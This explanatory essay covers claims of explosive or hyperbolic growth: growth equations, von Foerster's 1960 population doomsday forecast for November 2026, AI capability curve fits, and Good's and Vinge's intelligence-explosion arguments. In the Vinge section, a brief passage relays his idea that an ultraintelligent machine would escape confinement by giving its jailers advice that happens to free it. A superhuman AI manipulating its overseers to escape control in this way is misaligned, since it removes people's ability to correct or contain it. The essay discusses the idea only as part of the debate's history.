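# The claim that technological growth has become explosive, and the dispute over when

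## What exponential, hyperbolic and explosive growth mean

Explosive growth is growth far faster than any that came before it. Since 1960 scientists, futurists and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have claimed that population, world output, computing power or the abilities of AI systems are about to grow this way, or have already begun to. Many of them call the change a technological singularity, meaning roughly a period of technical change too fast for people to follow or control. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and writers have used the word loosely ever since. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, including the moment when change starts to slow down.

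The claims usually come with a date, which usually comes from fitting a curve to past figures and extending it forward. Most of the disagreement is about which curve to use. An exponential, a hyperbola and an S-shaped logistic curve can nearly match for years and then diverge widely.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the quantity of interest, say the number of people alive or the speed of a computer. Much of the literature starts from one equation:

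dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A is rising. On the right, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p, the growth exponent, sets how strongly the speed depends on A's current size. If p is 0, the speed is constant and A rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, A rises faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential.

With p = 1 the speed is proportional to the size, and the solution is exponential growth:

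A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

Here A₀ is the starting size and e is about 2.718. The percentage growth rate is constant, so the doubling time is also constant, at about 0.69 divided by k. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles roughly every 23 years, whatever its size.

With p = 2 the percentage rate is itself proportional to A, so a quantity that has doubled also grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Sandberg's example is a model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which more people produce more inventions and more inventions feed more people. The solution is easiest to see upside down. When p = 2, the reciprocal 1/A falls by the same amount every year, along a straight line that must hit zero:

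A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

A becomes infinite when 1/A reaches zero, which happens at the finite time t = 1/(kA₀). Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The growth is called hyperbolic because the curve is a hyperbola.

Suppose two quantities, one growing exponentially and the other hyperbolically, both start at 1 and initially grow at a continuous rate of 10% a year (k = 0.1 in each equation). After two years the exponential has reached 1.22 and the hyperbola 1.25, a gap too small to detect in most real data. Their subsequent doublings are as follows.

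| Level reached | Exponential: year | Hyperbola: year | Hyperbola: time for that doubling | Hyperbola: yearly growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 10% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5 years | 20% |
| 4 | 13.9 | 7.5 | 2.5 years | 40% |
| 8 | 20.8 | 8.75 | 15 months | 80% |
| 16 | 27.7 | 9.38 | 7.5 months | 160% |
| 32 | 34.7 | 9.69 | under 4 months | 320% |
| 64 | 41.6 | 9.84 | 8 weeks | 640% |
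| 1,024 | 69.3 | 9.99 | under 4 days | 10,240% |
| infinity | never | 10 | – | – |

Each doubling of the hyperbola takes half as long as the one before, so doubling times of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on add up to 10. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) repeats an old argument about AI that uses the same kind of series. If computers double in speed every two years and then take over the research, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months and the next three months, so infinitely many doublings occur before a fixed date.

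The date of the singularity depends heavily on p. For any p above 1, it comes after 1/((p − 1)g) years, where g is the starting annual growth rate. Starting from the same 10%, that is 5 years for p = 3, 20 for p = 1.5 and 100 for p = 1.1, so a small error in the estimated exponent can move a forecast by decades. Other equations are also possible, and Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that some grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity.

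Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects a quantity to actually become infinite. In the example, all the growth from one million upward would have to happen in about the last five minutes of year 10, and no population or factory could grow that fast. Hutter thinks that the laws of physics probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense. Some economists go further and reject any model in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, arguing that infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg replies that a formula can describe the present well without holding for all time, and he quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat such singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Ord similarly thinks that something the model leaves out must take over before the date. The formula must therefore fail by then at the latest. A plateau,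 a collapse or a new kind of society could follow, and the equation can't be used to predict which.

### Why an exponential has no knee

The "knee" of an exponential curve, where it seems to turn upward after a nearly flat stretch on an ordinary chart, depends on the chart's vertical scale. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, has argued that many technologies are near the knee of their curves. But moving forward along an exponential by a given number of years multiplies every value by the same factor, which has the same effect as stretching the vertical axis. Any two parts of the curve that cover the same number of years are therefore identical once rescaled.

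Where an exponential appears to bend depends on how many years the chart covers. On a square chart of the first 50 years of the 10% exponential, the line passes 45 degrees at about year 34, when A is near 30. On a chart of the same size covering 100 years, it passes 45 degrees at about year 77, and year 34 lies on the flat part, at little more than a thousandth of the chart's height. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) plots one exponential on four charts and moves the bend from time 70 to time 7.

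Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in The Technium, argues that the steep part of the curve appears wherever the chart ends, so people in every age would see a singularity just ahead. This is true of an exponential but not of a hyperbola. If a hyperbola has its singularity at year 10, the singularity stays there however the curve is drawn and whether the observer is at year 2 or year 9. Kelly's argument refutes claims based on the look of a curve, but a claim that growth has been hyperbolic has to be tested against the data.

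The simplest way to check is to plot the curve on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on this axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential becomes a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate, and its apparent knee disappears. A hyperbola still bends upward, while a logistic curve starts straight and then flattens.

This works only when the time axis is linear. Some well-known charts also put time on a logarithmic scale, counted backward from the present. This places the present infinitely far along the axis, so a line can seem to approach the present rapidly whatever year the chart was made. Kurzweil, who made one such chart, agrees in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that extending its line is "utterly invalid".

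### The ceiling that early data cannot show

Real growth runs into limits. The standard way to add one is to slow growth in proportion to how much of the available room is already full:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

The solution, A(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), is the logistic curve, where M is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at its midpoint t₀, where A is half of M. While A is much smaller than M, the term 1 − A/M in the growth equation is almost exactly 1, so growth is nearly exponential. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) tabulates how slowly the two curves separate. When the logistic curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11% higher. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, and at the midpoint the exponential is twice as high. Early data therefore look nearly the same whether the ceiling is ten times today's level or a million times.

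Modis holds that all natural growth is logistic, and that a quantity can rise at most about fourteenfold between an apparent knee in its curve and its ceiling. The first claim is plausible over the very long run. The second is much weaker, because it rests on three cases (American oil, world population and transistors on a chip) in which he chose where to put the knee. For transistors, he also set the fitted curve to level off by the late 2020s, which assumes the ceiling that the case is supposed to demonstrate.

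A recent dispute shows how much the fitting method matters. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. It found that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models from METR's data and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a doubling from two minutes to four counts as much as one from two hours to four. The paper instead minimised squared errors in the raw times, so the few newest models determine nearly all of the fit.

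A logistic curve has less than one doubling left once it passes its midpoint. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed midpoint. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over four times as long, so the simple logistic fit has failed. But its makers had not offered it as a forecast, and they were right on the broader point that data alone could not rule out either curve. The data would still not reveal a later ceiling.

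### Four meanings of passing the threshold

The word "singularity" covers several claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought: accelerating change, an event horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future, and an intelligence explosion. When judging whether a threshold has been passed, it helps to split accelerating change into two claims, that change is large and that it is speeding up, because the first can be true without the second.

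The most modest claim is that change has become large enough to notice. Kurzweil falls back on this in his answer to Kelly, where he grants that an exponential looks the same everywhere but calls it explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same three doublings from 10 million changed ordinary life. Testing such a claim requires a level, ideally fixed in advance, such as the share of people who use a technology or the share of work that machines do. Without one, as Modis complains, the threshold is wherever most observers feel the number is high. And since a lasting exponential eventually passes every level, crossing one does not reveal the shape of the curve.

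A stronger claim is that the growth rate itself is rising. Evidence for this would be successively shorter doubling times, or an upward bend on a logarithmic chart that lasts longer than a good year or two. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. In a comment below the post, Paul Christiano pointed to world population as a large exception, since its growth rate rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. The choice of measure can also determine whether growth looks exponential. Chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord notes that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

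Economists who write about AI often use "explosive" to mean a high growth rate instead, commonly a rise in world output of 30% or more a year. At that rate, output would double in under three years. Growth would have to speed up from today's few per cent a year to reach 30%, but if it then stayed at 30%, it would be exponential again.

Others use "explosive" to mean that a feedback loop has become self-sustaining. The classic case is the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines that surpass people at all intellectual work design better machines, which design better ones still. A rising growth rate alone cannot establish this, because more money, staff or chips could produce the same rise. Progress that kept accelerating while those outside inputs stayed fixed would be better evidence. One could also estimate p, which is above 1 if doubling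 capability more than doubles the speed of improvement. Ord counts a value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, since the outcome depends on capability levels that nobody has reached yet. He would also want to know how p is changing and how short each cycle of the loop can become.

The last claim is that people can no longer predict or control events. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 of "a point where our old models must be discarded" and of a runaway beyond hope of control. To test prediction, one can score dated forecasts and check whether errors at a fixed range, such as two years ahead, are growing. To test control, one can look at what happens when the people responsible try to stop or correct a system. Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, objects that foresight never fails at a single date, because some things are unpredictable within seconds and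 others are predictable for billions of years. That is a good reason to distrust an exact date for this threshold, but forecasts could still get worse across many fields at once, and people could still lose control of a particular system. Neither would require hyperbolic growth. Ord points out that if AI research ran at ten times its present speed, with the shape of its growth curve unchanged, it would make a decade of progress each year and bring many of the same dangers.

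## The 1960 forecast that world population would become infinite in November 2026

World population is the best-documented case of growth that sped up for centuries. In November 1960, the journal *Science* published *Doomsday*, by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Mora and Amiot. They fitted a curve to almost two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

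### Why a larger population might grow faster

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows the growth of an animal population. More animals compete for the same food, predators find them more easily, and numbers level off along a logistic curve. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, but argued that people might be different because they can communicate. Instead of competing, they form coalitions, until the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition could be more effective, so each addition to the population might make everyone safer and raise the growth rate.

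They wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. The yearly increase is that rate times N, so dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k). This is the standard growth equation with p = 1 + 1/k, and its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K sets the scale and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The authors called t₀ "doomsday".

To find the constants they collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out those that seemed to copy one another. A least-squares fit gave

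N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

With k at 0.990, p is 2.01, so the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. The estimates scattered around it by about 7%, which is a good fit. But nobody had counted the world's people for most of those centuries, and the scatter doesn't measure errors that the estimates share.

On this curve, each doubling takes half the time remaining before t₀. (The paper gives 0.445 instead of a half, a figure that doesn't follow from its own constants.) Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the implied doubling time at five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

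Other assumptions lead to the same curve. In Kremer's model, the extra growth comes from inventions. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) instead makes growth proportional to the number of possible pairs of people, which is close to N²/2 when N is large. The pairs are meant to represent reproduction, which is hard to believe as a cause, since doubling the number of strangers in the world does not double the number of children each person has. A good fit is therefore evidence that p was near 2, but not for any one explanation. The paper also points out that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. If the same model moves forward in separate steps, population grows explosively but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

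### What the authors meant by the date

The fit gave t₀ as 2026.87, with an error of 5.5 years either way, or a range of 2021 to 2032. The two decimal places narrow the date to about four days in mid-November, one of which was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, says the day was chosen as a joke in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

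The paper contains other jokes. Running the curve backward puts a lone "Adam" 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe. Using the figures available to them, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Space travel might relieve the crowding, but only if the emigrants were not allowed to return.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" made a serious argument against both sides of the population debate. Pessimists expected famine, while optimists trusted technology to feed everyone. The paper sided with the optimists on food, because people had managed to feed themselves through a hundred generations and several technological revolutions. But it concluded that people would run out of room instead, and that its authors' great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". It proposed a "peoplo-stat",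 a control mechanism that would keep births equal to deaths. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, or bringing the average family down to a little over two children.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. Luis Rocha, who later discussed the paper with him, gives a similar account in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He describes the paper as a tongue-in-cheek attack on static models and a plea for people to control their numbers before the planet's limits do. But when mathematicians and demographers wrote to Science calling the work ridiculous, von Foerster and his co-authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusions, according to Antena 3's *Apocalipsa* (2026).

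### When the population left the curve

The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with rounded UN population estimates. The last column uses the unrounded figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Recorded against formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
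| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 8% below |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | – |

For thirty years, then, including in 1970, the formula's population figures were too low. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes the demographer Harold Dorn, who wrote in Science in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula came closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections did.

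Demographers also objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This limit rules out an infinite population but little of the forecast before that, because the formula's doubling time does not fall to nine months until May 2025, when the predicted population is already 120 billion.

The population's growth rate diverged from the formula's long before the totals did. It peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to ABC News figures cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The formula's rate for that year was about 1.5%, so the population was then growing faster than the formula predicted. Over the 1960s the population grew by 22%, against 17% for the formula. In the 1970s the two were nearly level, at 20% and 21%. In the 1980s the population again grew by 20%, but the formula predicted 27%.

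By then the population was ahead of the forecast curve, and on the UN's present figures it did not fall below it until about the start of 1994. Alan MacEachern, a historian at Western University in Canada, told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) shows the population still ahead of the curve in 1994. The 1993 and 1994 dates therefore describe the same crossing. The break became visible in the population totals thirty years after the growth rate had stopped rising.

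### Why fertility fell

Population growth had sped up mainly because fewer people were dying, not because families were having more babies. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) credits medicine, sanitation and better food supplies with keeping more children alive. Falling death rates can raise growth only so far. In 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, so even if nobody had died, the population could have grown by only about 3.5% a year. Under the formula, growth exceeds that rate from 1999 onward. For the population to follow the curve, the birth rate would have had to start rising and keep rising.

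The average number of births per woman has fallen from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to have the family they want, and contraception let them stop there. In cities, children cost more to raise and contribute less work than on a farm. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) adds wider access to education, which tends to delay marriage and gives women more to do besides raising children. Demographers call this sequence, in which deaths fall first and births follow, the demographic transition.

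Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, but the paper ends with a call for them to do so. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, the cut the authors wanted. It fell mostly because of couples' own decisions, with some governments pushing hard, and not because of a worldwide control mechanism. The population is still growing because people live longer and the large generations born earlier are still having children.

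### How the date passed, and where population may peak

On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. The mathematician Sarah Hart had explained the forecast on BBC radio the day before, and her *News just in* (2026) sets out the paper's idea that human ingenuity could make growth faster than exponential. Life.ru's *Учёные объяснили, почему «конец света» 13 ноября 2026 года не наступил* (2026) reported that a conference on the failed apocalypse opened on 13 November at the Complexity Science Hub, a research centre in Vienna. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) and Origo both wrongly described the model as exponential growth, which could not have produced a date.

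The economist Javier Birchenall, who had reviewed the forecast for Science that autumn, told ABC News that its figures made sense until around the 1980s. He saw it as a provocative warning about exceptional growth. By the time the forecast failed, as Gibbs notes, many countries had begun to worry about low birth rates and shrinking workforces instead.

In the UN projection that most of the coverage cited, the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in 2084 (Geekweek, *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?*, 2026) and falls to about 10.2 billion by 2100 (Correio do Estado, *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo*, 2026). The demographer Peter McDonald told ABC News that fertility is difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead, so the 2084 date is uncertain too.

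The physicist Victor Yakovenko expects a much earlier peak. His paper *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fitted the population record again, this time from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years. (The paper's abstract gives a constant that implies a shorter doubling time, but the longer one fits its data.) Growth then sped up gradually, and around 1700 it switched to faster, hyperbolic growth that lasted until about 2000. On his plot of 1/N against time, where N is population, the straight line for 1700 to 2000 reaches zero in 2030, close to the 2026 date forecast in 1960.

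This supports von Foerster on the last three centuries but not on the earlier ones. Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 would reach infinity in 3130, so a forecast made from his figures in Elizabeth I's reign would have missed 2026 by more than a thousand years rather than by 110. The papers disagree partly because they use different reconstructions of the ancient and medieval population. Yakovenko attributes the change in the curve to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and points out that population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion from 1700 to 2000. The timing fits, but two quantities that both rise steeply over the same centuries will often correlate, whichever drives the other.

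The date is also less firm than it looks. Yakovenko recounts that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000 and got k values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three are near the 1 of a simple hyperbola. He rejects the later two because, once the population data after 2000 are included, they don't fit the particular way in which he rounds off the infinity:

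N = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²)

Here C is a constant and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030 the curve is nearly a hyperbola, but it peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines. Because the curve is symmetrical about 2030, the predicted population falls as it rose, reaching 5.8 billion by 2062. The symmetry comes from the choice of formula, not from anything about births or deaths.

The World Bank series that Yakovenko used stood at 8.06 billion in mid-2023, and the world has been adding roughly 70 million people a year, so it would have passed his forecast maximum by about the end of 2025. Bradshaw (2026) instead fitted a version of the logistic model to the decades since growth began to slow and found that the population could reach 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. In Bradshaw's analysis, as in Yakovenko's, growth sped up until the 1950s (Flinders University, *Global human population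 pushing Earth past breaking point*, 2026).

### The loop from people to ideas

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander treats the end of this acceleration as the central event in the history of growth. He argues that population growth and invention reinforced each other through most of history, as in Kremer's model. Yakovenko derives his equations from much the same feedback loop, with a variable for knowledge and technology that grows in proportion both to itself and to the population. In Alexander's view, the world was heading for a singularity in the twenty-first century until around 1960, when technology and wealth kept growing but no longer led to more children.

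The argument explains population well, because the fall in birth rates is documented. It is less successful at explaining why technology and output did not grow explosively. A child born in 1970 would not have invented anything until the 1990s, so smaller generations can't explain any slowdown before then. Countries also kept moving a growing share of their people into research, which should have offset some of the loss. Perhaps ideas were also getting harder to find, in which case the loop was weakening for a second reason, unrelated to birth rates.

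Alexander suggests that AI could restore the feedback loop. If money can buy machines that do research, growth can produce more researchers without anyone having more children or waiting twenty years for them to grow up. He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. Hyperbolic growth would return only if the machines could replace human researchers almost completely and each round of their discoveries paid for a larger round of research.

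## Vernor Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 for superhuman machines

In von Foerster's equation, growth sped up because more people could achieve more together. I. J. Good described a loop that needed no extra people. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), written a year before von Foerster's population forecast, argued that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. In this loop, the ability of machines grew instead of the population, and the threshold was the moment when machines took over their own design. Vernor Vinge later estimated that this moment would come between 2005 and 2030.

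### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
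4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to dispute, because a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. The fourth step, Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, is much less secure, because the improvements can level off. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10% more capable, the next adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, the machines will never be more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires gains that hold up from one generation to the next, and researchers now use models of the loop to estimate whether they would.

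Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to carry out a great many operations in parallel. No one had built one by the end of the century, but his argument could still hold, since none of its five steps depends on when the machine arrives.

### Vinge's four routes and the hardware trend

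Vinge (1993) took up Good's runaway in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might appear. Researchers might build a superhuman AI. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up". People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman themselves, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

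The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge thought it foolish to expect human-level AI before computers were as powerful as a brain. Since the software would probably take many false starts, he expected the hardware to be well beyond the brain's power by the time anyone succeeded, and machines more intelligent than people to follow shortly afterwards.

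From this he concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He chose this window by judgement and attached no probability to it, whereas von Foerster had fitted his date to a table of figures.

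His source for the hardware trend was *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Vinge also described a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. Counted from 1992, that means 2002 to 2032, almost the same span as Vinge's. But Moravec's estimate covered only the hardware. Vinge expected AI to need hardware more powerful than the brain and time to develop the software, yet his window ends two years before Moravec's range does. His dates are consistent with his reasoning only if hardware matches the brain fairly early in that range, or if one of the other routes succeeds first.

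Participants in the workshop also disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain. One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, they close the smaller gap by about 2012 and the larger one by about 2059. Vinge thought that with the larger gap the singularity might never happen. In that case, engineers would become unable to manage the complexity of their own designs, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Computing power in fact kept growing, and much of the growth came from processors working in parallel.

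A hardware trend may also be the wrong thing to extrapolate. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish "grind" from insight. The combined work of thousands of engineers produces fairly predictable progress, but nobody can say when a new idea will come, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. A hardware forecast can give a date for AI only if AI requires no new insights, and forecasters often don't address whether it does. Vinge allowed for software problems but didn't estimate how long they would last.

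### Why he thought prediction would fail

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that did the same at much higher speeds to bring a change as large as the one from animals to people. They could also build still more intelligent machines, at ever shorter intervals. Vinge called this an "exponential runaway", though it would be faster than exponential.

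Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, so speed alone would not make the future unknowable. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from a human mind as a human mind differs from a dog's. Such minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, so that even the idea of a separate self would no longer apply. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers, whose job was to imagine specific futures, already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Good had expressed a similar thought when he asked who he was to guess what design principles ultraintelligent machines would devise.

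Vinge was less hopeful than Good about control. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that locking it up would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

### The replies of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on these claims. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Good and Moravec were invited but did not comment.

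Hanson disputed the speed in his own comment, arguing that improvements get harder because people usually make the easy ones first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Believers in a runaway often imagine an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter and then, being smarter, completes the next 1% sooner, which assumes that every 1% is equally hard to gain. Better computers had also helped engineers for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. This is good evidence that better tools need not accelerate progress, but people were still doing much of the work, and Good's argument is about what happens when they no longer do it.

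Max More, a philosopher, had no doubt that AI would reach human level, but he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". However fast a machine thinks, it has to wait for experimental results, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before they saw much gain in productivity. More therefore expected even a sudden leap in intelligence to change the world gradually.

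Vinge replied that he still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He also suggested how the whole forecast might fail. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which he did not claim was true, the effectiveness of software would rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of hardware power would improve software by the same fixed amount.

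Several commentators rejected Vinge's idea of an opaque wall. He had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can and so could understand a much more capable mind in general terms. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that even an uncertain prediction is useful if it shows that some futures are more probable than others. Physics already rules some out, since even a superintelligence almost certainly could not send signals faster than light.

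Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson and increasingly found the more level-headed view plausible. He reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. On this view, nothing would become infinite. The second claim is easier to believe than an opaque wall, but harder to test, because understanding comes in degrees. In the mailing-list thread *Singularity*, the organiser of the debate conceded that he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept specific enough for a focused discussion.

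### Whether forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes

Platt's complaint suggests that dates for AI may depend more on the people who give them than on the technology. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She found that their dates matched the years they would turn seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly generalised this, on anecdotal evidence, as the Maes-Garreau law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, most favourable predictions about a future technology give the latest date at which the forecaster could still be alive to see it.

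Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a much larger collection. Researchers had assembled 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range, which turns Vinge's window into 2017. He and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster was likely to die for 55 of the predictions. If the law were true, most of those 55 dates would be close to the forecaster's expected year of death, but only 12 (22%) were within five years of it.

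The strict law therefore fails for AI predictions in general. The looser suspicion that forecasters like to place the event within their own lifetimes fits the predictions better, because a date thirty years before the forecaster's death counts against the law but is consistent with the suspicion. Maes had also looked at people who hoped to escape death through the technology they were predicting, and they had more at stake than most AI forecasters. Vinge died in 2024, aged 79, before the end of his window.

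Armstrong and Sotala found more support for an old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Predicting at that distance is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem relevant but is too far off to embarrass them during their careers. Of the 95 predictions, 34 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The midpoint of Vinge's range was 24 years ahead, and Moravec's was 25.

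Another of their findings, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, not whether the forecaster was an expert, and Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again and found that 36% of them fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 54% for researchers working specifically on general AI, 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The predictions therefore still cluster in that range, but to a different degree in each group. The error doesn't affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't separate experts from non-experts, although repeated entries probably mean that the 55 predictions came from fewer than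 55 people.

If forecasters in every decade say AI is twenty years away, the date they give is better evidence of when they were speaking than of when AI will come. This pattern isn't evidence that AI will never come, and anyone who keeps repeating a twenty-year forecast may eventually be right. But Vinge's dates deserve little weight beyond the hardware argument behind them.

### What remains of the window

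By mid-November 2026, nearly 22 of the window's 26 years had passed. Vinge was right that no superhuman intelligence would appear before 2005, though few people in 1993 would have disagreed. Current forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, so some fall within his window and others after it.

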